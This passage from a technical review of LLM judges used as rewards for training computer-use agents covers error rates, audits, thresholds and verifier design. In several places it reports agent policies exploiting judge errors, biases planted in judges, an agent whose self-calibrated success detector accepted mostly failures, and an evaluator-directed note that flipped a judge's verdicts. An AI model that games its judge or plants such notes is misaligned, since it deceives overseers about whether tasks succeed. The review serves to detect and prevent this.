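| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

If a judge's TPR and FPR stay constant, any change in the real success rate changes its acceptance rate by that amount times Youden's index. The index can't exceed 1, so the acceptance rate can't rise faster than the success rate. It did rise faster for all three, so if the checker's labels are right, the judges' error rates must have changed.

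The change was largest for CUAJudge. The share of attempts that were false positives, minus the share that were false negatives, grew by 25 percentage points, and most of that policy's apparent improvement wasn't real.

OS-Themis had the smallest difference but was very strict. Its acceptance rate was 16.9 points below the checker's at the start of training and 13.9 points below at the end, so it became more lenient relative to the checker while still accepting fewer runs.

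*VeriCUA* also compared its judge's verdicts with the checkers' results during training. The judge can send a second model to inspect the live environment before deciding. The trained judge agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of attempts, close to the 82.0% that its 4-billion-parameter version scored on held-out desktop runs. An untrained judge with the same design agreed on 77.8%. The trained judge's lead shrank slightly, from 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second.

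The steady agreement is only partly reassuring, because the judge was probably trained on the same tasks as the policy and the paper doesn't report an FPR. A minimum can be calculated from its other figures. The judge was wrong or undecided on 18.6% of attempts, and false negatives and undecided cases account for at most 5 percentage points of that, so false positives made up at least 13.6% of all attempts. The FPR was at least that high, since it divides the same false positives by failed attempts alone.

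### Does a judge work on new tasks?

Training can also take a policy to tasks unlike those in the held-out set. In the leave-one-benchmark-out test described earlier, the chosen judges averaged only 2.2 points behind the best, but their accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 94.9% across benchmarks. This result supports using an existing benchmark to choose a judge, but not assuming that the judge's error rates on that benchmark will carry over to new tasks.

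A larger change of setting can raise error rates more. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested WebJudge-7B, a small judge trained on web runs, on mobile runs. Its accuracy was 76.3%, lower than all 30 main judges'. The published accuracy and precision imply that it accepted about 42% of failed runs. Web training may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, because the same method reached 87.6% with GPT-5-mini and prompts adapted for phones. The researchers didn't report how the small model performed before its web training.

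Training a judge can still help on unfamiliar tasks. *VeriCUA* trained its judge only on desktop tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter version, agreement with the checkers rose by 8.3 points on desktop runs, 4 points on mobile runs and 1.3 points on web runs. *CODA* (2025) reports that a judge it trained was more precise on AgentRewardBench and ScienceBoard, two benchmarks it describes as outside the training domain. But its training data included WebArena runs, and AgentRewardBench also uses WebArena tasks.

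Judges tuned on a few examples transfer especially badly to new cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that calibrated its own success detector on 16 episodes. The detector later accepted 699 attempts, 91% of which were failures.

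### Auditing the judge during training

To learn a judge's current error rates, developers need labels for the current policy's runs:

1. Collect all the runs from a short stretch of training, along with the judge's verdicts.
2. Draw separate random samples of the accepted runs and the rejected runs.
3. Label both samples with a checker, or with people who can't see the verdicts.
4. Multiply the results back up to the size of each group, then calculate the error rates.

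For the third step, developers should run the checker, or save the machine's state, before they reset the environment. *VeriCUA* notes that repeating an agent's actions may not reproduce the run's final state, and that screenshots can miss details such as unsaved edits.

Suppose the policy makes 10,000 attempts and the judge accepts 1,500. Auditors label 200 accepted runs and find 30 failures. They also label 200 rejected runs and find 4 successes. Each labelled acceptance represents 7.5 runs, and each labelled rejection represents 42.5:

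| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,275 | 170 | 1,445 |
| Failure | 225 | 8,330 | 8,555 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 1,275 / 1,500, or 85%. Recall is 1,275 / 1,445, or 88%, and the FPR is 225 / 8,555, or 2.6%. Without weighting, the 400 labels would give a recall of 98% and an FPR of 13%. Both are wrong because the audit heavily oversampled accepted runs by design.

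Sampling accepted and rejected runs separately requires extra arithmetic, but it is worthwhile because a simple random sample of 400 runs would include only about 60 accepted runs, of which about 9 would be false positives.

Allowing for chance in the audit's sample of accepted runs, the FPR could be from about 1.9% to 3.6%. Recall is much less certain, at about 75% to 95%, because the estimate depends on only four missed successes. Labelling more rejected runs would improve the recall estimate most. If several runs come from the same task, both ranges should be wider.

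Repeated audits should compare the FPR as well as precision. Suppose later in training the judge accepts 4,000 of 10,000 attempts, and the audit again finds 30 failures among 200 accepted runs and 4 successes among 200 rejected ones. Precision is still 85%, but the judge now accepts an estimated 600 of 6,480 failures, an FPR of 9.3%. Precision hasn't dropped, even though the judge has become more lenient, because the policy succeeds more often.

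Sorting the false positives by type can show whether training is reinforcing one type of mistake. Auditors can also compare the policy with a second policy trained on checker rewards, as in the experiment on wrong-object failures. The second policy also becomes more capable, but it is never rewarded for fooling the judge.

*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but the second measurement may reveal a problem too late to prevent it. In one study it reviews, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Several audits during training would be safer, though at OSReward's rate, people would need about 310 hours to label 400 runs.

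Some developers update the judge as well as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on runs from the current policy. This keeps the judge's training data close to the policy's current behaviour, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a new, less visible form of reward hacking can develop as the two are updated together. An updated judge also needs a new audit, because the old error rates were measured on the previous version.

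### What to watch between audits

We can't tell from the judge's rewards alone whether the policy is improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrated this by applying three definitions of a correct answer to one simulated training record. The rewards were identical each time, but real correctness rose under two definitions and eventually fell under the third.

To get a signal that is independent of the judge, developers can include some tasks that have a checker and plot the judge's average reward against the environment success rate on those tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls a similar measure the *reward-correctness gap*. With yes-or-no rewards, the gap is the share of attempts that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives.

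A widening gap is a warning, but a judge can also get worse while the gap stays the same. The example judge's gap is 9 points when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and it should shrink to zero by the time the policy succeeds half the time if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the gap is still 9 points then and recall hasn't changed, the FPR has risen from 10% to 28%. Developers should therefore plot false positives and false negatives separately, which they can do with the same data.

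Training should still use the judge's reward on these tasks and only record the checker's result. If the checker supplied the reward, training would not reinforce behavior that exploits the judge's errors there, and the gap could stay small even as such behavior increased on other tasks.

Tasks with checkers may not represent tasks without them. Programs can most easily check results such as a changed setting or a saved file, which may also be easier for a judge to verify than the quality of a drawing. Developers may also have trained or tuned the judge on the same tasks. In each audit, people should therefore label some runs from tasks without a checker.

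## How should false positives be traded against false negatives?

A stricter judge usually has a lower false positive rate, but it also rejects more real successes. The right balance depends on how often the agent succeeds and how much harm each type of error does. If the agent mostly fails, a strict judge is usually better, as long as it doesn't reject nearly everything.

### A cost rule

Suppose a share b of attempts succeed. Let v be the benefit of accepting a success instead of rejecting it, and c the cost of accepting a failure instead of rejecting it. Compared with rejecting everything, the average gain per attempt is:

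gain = b × TPR × v − (1 − b) × FPR × c

Lowering the threshold is worth doing only while:

increase in TPR / increase in FPR > c × (1 − b) / (v × b)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. If 10% of attempts succeed and v equals c, the slope must exceed 9, because there are nine failures for every success. Each extra percentage point of FPR must then raise recall by more than nine points. If half the attempts succeed, the slope only has to exceed 1.

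Under the same rule, a judge that returns a probability should accept a run when its probability of success is above c / (v + c). This threshold is 50% if a false acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much. The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 75% of the runs scored 0.75 succeeded. A judge calibrated on one agent's runs will be overconfident about an agent that succeeds much less often.

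A developer filtering runs for fine-tuning could estimate v and c by training on datasets with different numbers of failures. In reinforcement learning, both values keep changing. With GRPO, the effect of accepting a failure depends on how many other attempts in the group the judge accepts. The harm also depends on whether the policy can repeat the failure, which developers may not discover until late in training. The best threshold also changes because b differs between tasks and rises as the policy improves.

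### Why rejecting nearly everything fails

A judge can reach 100% precision by accepting only a few unmistakable successes, but a policy learns very little from it. Suppose a policy succeeds 5% of the time and the judge never accepts a failure. A judge with 90% recall accepts at least one attempt in 31% of groups of eight, compared with only 4% for a judge with 10% recall. The policy learns nothing from groups in which no attempt is accepted.

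Wan and colleagues compared policies trained with OS-Themis, the strict reward model described earlier, and CUAJudge, the reward model that became much more lenient during training. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the policy, the average success rate on the Chrome training tasks was 12.6% with OS-Themis and 34.2% with CUAJudge. On operating-system tasks, it was 20.5% and 49.8%. The gap was much smaller for a second policy model, and the two reward models gave similar results on test tasks. The strict reward model had no clear advantage in any of these comparisons, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two reward models differ in more than strictness.

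### What a lower threshold buys

Wan and colleagues also varied the threshold on their own judge's score. The area under the ROC curve was 0.935 on AgentRewardBench and 0.920 on OmniGUIRewardBench. It was only 0.808 on CUAStepBench, for which they had selected runs whose outcome is unclear from the screenshots.

The two reported points on the AgentRewardBench curve were chosen to match the false positive rates of two rival judges, which work out to about 6.4% and 10.6%. Recall is 70% at the lower rate and 80% at the higher one, so it rises by about 2.4 percentage points for each extra point of false positive rate. If a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, lowering the threshold in this range would be worthwhile only for an agent that succeeds on more than about 30% of attempts.

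Counting votes gives a similar choice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* ran six judging methods on GPT-5-mini and accepted a run if enough of them voted for success. Three votes gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while five gave 95.1% and 67.4%. The last three columns apply the cost rule to 1,000 attempts, counting +1 for each accepted success and −1 for each accepted failure:

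| Votes needed | Recall | FPR | Gain if 10% succeed | Gain if 25% succeed | Gain if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 93.3% | 11.6% | −11 | 146 | 408 |
| 4 of 6 | 84.1% | 7.5% | 16 | 154 | 383 |
| 5 of 6 | 67.4% | 3.9% | 32 | 139 | 318 |

Each of the three rules is best at one of these success rates. At 10%, requiring only three votes is worse than rejecting everything. A developer might therefore start by requiring five votes and relax the rule as the policy improves, but only after a new audit, because the judge's FPR may have risen.

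A judge's stated confidence may not be a usable score. In the same study, the simple judge rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and the rating was "high" for at least 95% of verdicts with every model.

Some newer models are built to return calibrated probabilities. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published in November 2026, the probabilities stated by Jev 1.14 differed from its actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. The paper used such probabilities to decide which cases to send to a stronger judge. On LLMBar, which tests whether written answers follow instructions, sending the least certain 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 matched the 91.7% accuracy of Opus alone. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, sending the least certain 41% gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

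Those tests used pairs of written answers instead of agent runs. Even a confident judge can be misled. When the researchers inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer, Jev reversed 23% of its correct verdicts, while another model, DReX-Max, reversed none. A policy in training also writes text that the judge reads, and raising the threshold doesn't help if that text increases the judge's confidence.

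### Leaving runs undecided

The ensemble in *CUARewardBench* treats disagreement between judges as uncertainty. It combines GLM-4.5V with a strict prompt, GLM-4.5V with a looser prompt, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt. It accepts a run only if all three accept it, rejects it only if all three reject it, and otherwise gives no verdict. Its precision is 89.8% and its negative predictive value is 93.3%.

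Both figures leave out the 94 undecided runs (35% of the set), of which 54 were successes. If a developer counts undecided runs as rejections, the negative predictive value falls to 67%, and recall is only 57%. The ensemble's precision would also be much lower for a weak agent, at about 48% if a tenth of its attempts succeeded.

The judges in *CUARewardBench* share many errors, although this result seems to conflict with OSReward, which found that majority votes add little because judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. Individually, the judges accepted 22, 39 and 24 of the 133 failures. All three accepted nine of the same failures, compared with about one if their errors were independent. The two judges with the strict prompt had only those nine false positives in common, so adding the third caught none. It made the rejections more reliable but lost three successes.

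A majority vote of the same three judges was 83.1% accurate, about one point better than the best single judge. This result agrees with OSReward. Requiring all three to agree gives more reliable verdicts because it sets aside the runs on which they disagree. Neither method removes the errors that the judges share, which a policy could learn to exploit. *CUARewardBench* didn't test the ensemble in reinforcement learning and acknowledges that the ensemble might discard valuable training examples.

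Undecided runs are most useful if something else can settle them, such as a checker, a person or a stronger judge. In GRPO, counting them as failures pushes the policy away from any that succeeded. Dropping them avoids this, but could leave few examples of tasks that are hard to verify.

### Stricter or better?

A judge that becomes stricter moves along its ROC curve, while a better judge has a higher curve. It can be hard to tell which has happened from one pair of error rates. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* replaced the models inside two older judges with GPT-5.2 and kept their prompts. These are the results on the WebTailBench runs:

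| Judge | Model | FPR | False negative rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

The new model made both older judges stricter. We can check whether it also made them better by accepting some of the new version's rejected runs at random. For WebVoyager's judge, accepting 39% of them would bring the FPR back to 45% and raise recall to 73%, close to the original 76%. Adjusting the judge's threshold should work better than accepting runs at random, so the new model probably did improve this judge.

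WebJudge fails the same test. Accepting a random share of the runs that the new version rejects, until its FPR is back at 22%, raises its recall to only 52%, compared with 67% for the original version. The new model may have made WebJudge stricter without making it better at separating successes from failures.

The Universal Verifier made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than either upgraded judge, which strictness alone can't explain. However, its designer had tuned it on these runs. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, it had a lower false positive rate than WebVoyager's upgraded judge (8% against 28%) but a higher false negative rate (31% against 18%).

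### Looking for more evidence

A judge that sees only screenshots can't confirm a change that none of them shows, whatever its threshold. VeriCUA, a verifier that Sun and colleagues described in October 2026, instead inspects the machine after the agent has finished:

1. It looks at which applications, folders and databases exist.
2. It turns the instruction into a list of requirements that it can check.
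3. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot, and uses the results to decide what to check next.
4. It accepts the run if it has confirmed every essential requirement, and rejects it if separate checks refute one. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

A judge can use the agent's own claim of success to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement was met. In one case, the task was to record a single video and the agent recorded three. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage, while two other judges accepted the run.

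Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a checker script that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA's undecided runs count as rejections except in the last column, and the AndroidWorld false positive rates come from reconstructed counts, which differ slightly from the published rates:

| Benchmark | Screenshot judge: recall, FPR | Generated script: recall, FPR | VeriCUA: recall, FPR | VeriCUA: accuracy | Undecided | Accuracy on decided runs |
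|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 70%, 15% | 85%, 20% | 88%, 7% | 90.5% | 18% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 75%, 28% | 78%, 26% | 71%, 14% | 79.5% | 22% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 60%, 25% | 73%, 22% | 60%, 5% | 86.4% | 30% | 91.6% |

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had higher recall and a lower FPR than both alternatives. On the other two benchmarks, it had somewhat lower recall than the generated scripts but a much lower FPR. The measured OSWorld FPR is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false positives to mistakes in OSWorld's own checkers.

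In another test on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of runs and had a recall of 58% when it could inspect only the screen. When it could also inspect files and databases, it decided 82% of runs and its recall rose to 88%. It accepted 3 of the 41 failed runs both times, so the extra evidence raised recall without adding false positives.

Adding new evidence also helped more than repeating the same checks. On a harder set of AndroidWorld runs, combining three passes of the same checks raised agreement with the official checker from 79.1% for the best single pass to 80.9%. Adding a pass that also had access to images raised agreement to 87.0% without increasing false positives.

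This approach needs access to the machine before anyone resets it. A pass takes about 100 seconds, compared with 60 for the generated script, and uses more than twice as many tokens. When VeriCUA has only a recording, it often falls back on an ordinary model judgment, as it did for 23% of WebArena runs.

### Precision or Youden's J?

Lù and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, as does *CUARewardBench*. Collot and colleagues' work on comparing models supports using J instead, as does the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, where the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Maximizing J means lowering the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve falls to 1. Under the cost rule, that is right if half the attempts succeed and the harm from a false acceptance equals the benefit from a correct one. If only a tenth succeed, it is right only when the harm is a ninth of the benefit.

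J is the better target for ranking agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested how well 30 judges reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. Balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as J, had a correlation of 0.87 with ranking quality, compared with 0.00 for precision.

The same study provides the most direct test of judges as rewards for agents. It trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO on easy AndroidWorld tasks, using either the official checker or one of three judges that shared a prompt. It then scored the agents with the official checker:

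| Reward | Precision | Recall | J (reconstructed) | Best success rate, easy tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checker | 98.6% | 87.2% | 0.86 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 0.85 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 0.72 | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% | 0.79 | 39.9% | 25.9% |

Neither precision nor J correctly ranks the judges by how well their agents performed. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, but GPT-5-mini trained a better agent. Qwen had a higher J than GPT-5.2, but its agent was no better overall and slightly worse on the easy tasks. The formula for GRPO's learning signal, J/σ, gives the right order for the easy tasks only while the agent succeeds on about 16% to 35% of attempts. Every agent's best success rate was above that range. The study apparently trained only one agent per reward, so a gap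 of two or three points could be chance.

J/σ is a reasonable target for GRPO when errors are close to random, because it ranks stricter judges higher while the policy mostly fails and more lenient ones higher later. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the equivalent target is J. Precision is a better target for filtering runs when new attempts are easy to generate, as long as the judge still accepts enough successes of every kind. None of these metrics is enough if the policy can learn to produce a particular false positive, because the error does more harm as the policy repeats it.

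A developer can also set a limit on the FPR and then choose the judge or threshold with the highest recall within that limit. For example, if a policy succeeds on 5% of attempts and the judge accepts 70% of the successes, keeping precision above 70% requires an FPR below about 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that a judge meets that limit, the developer would need it to reject all of about 190 independent failed runs.
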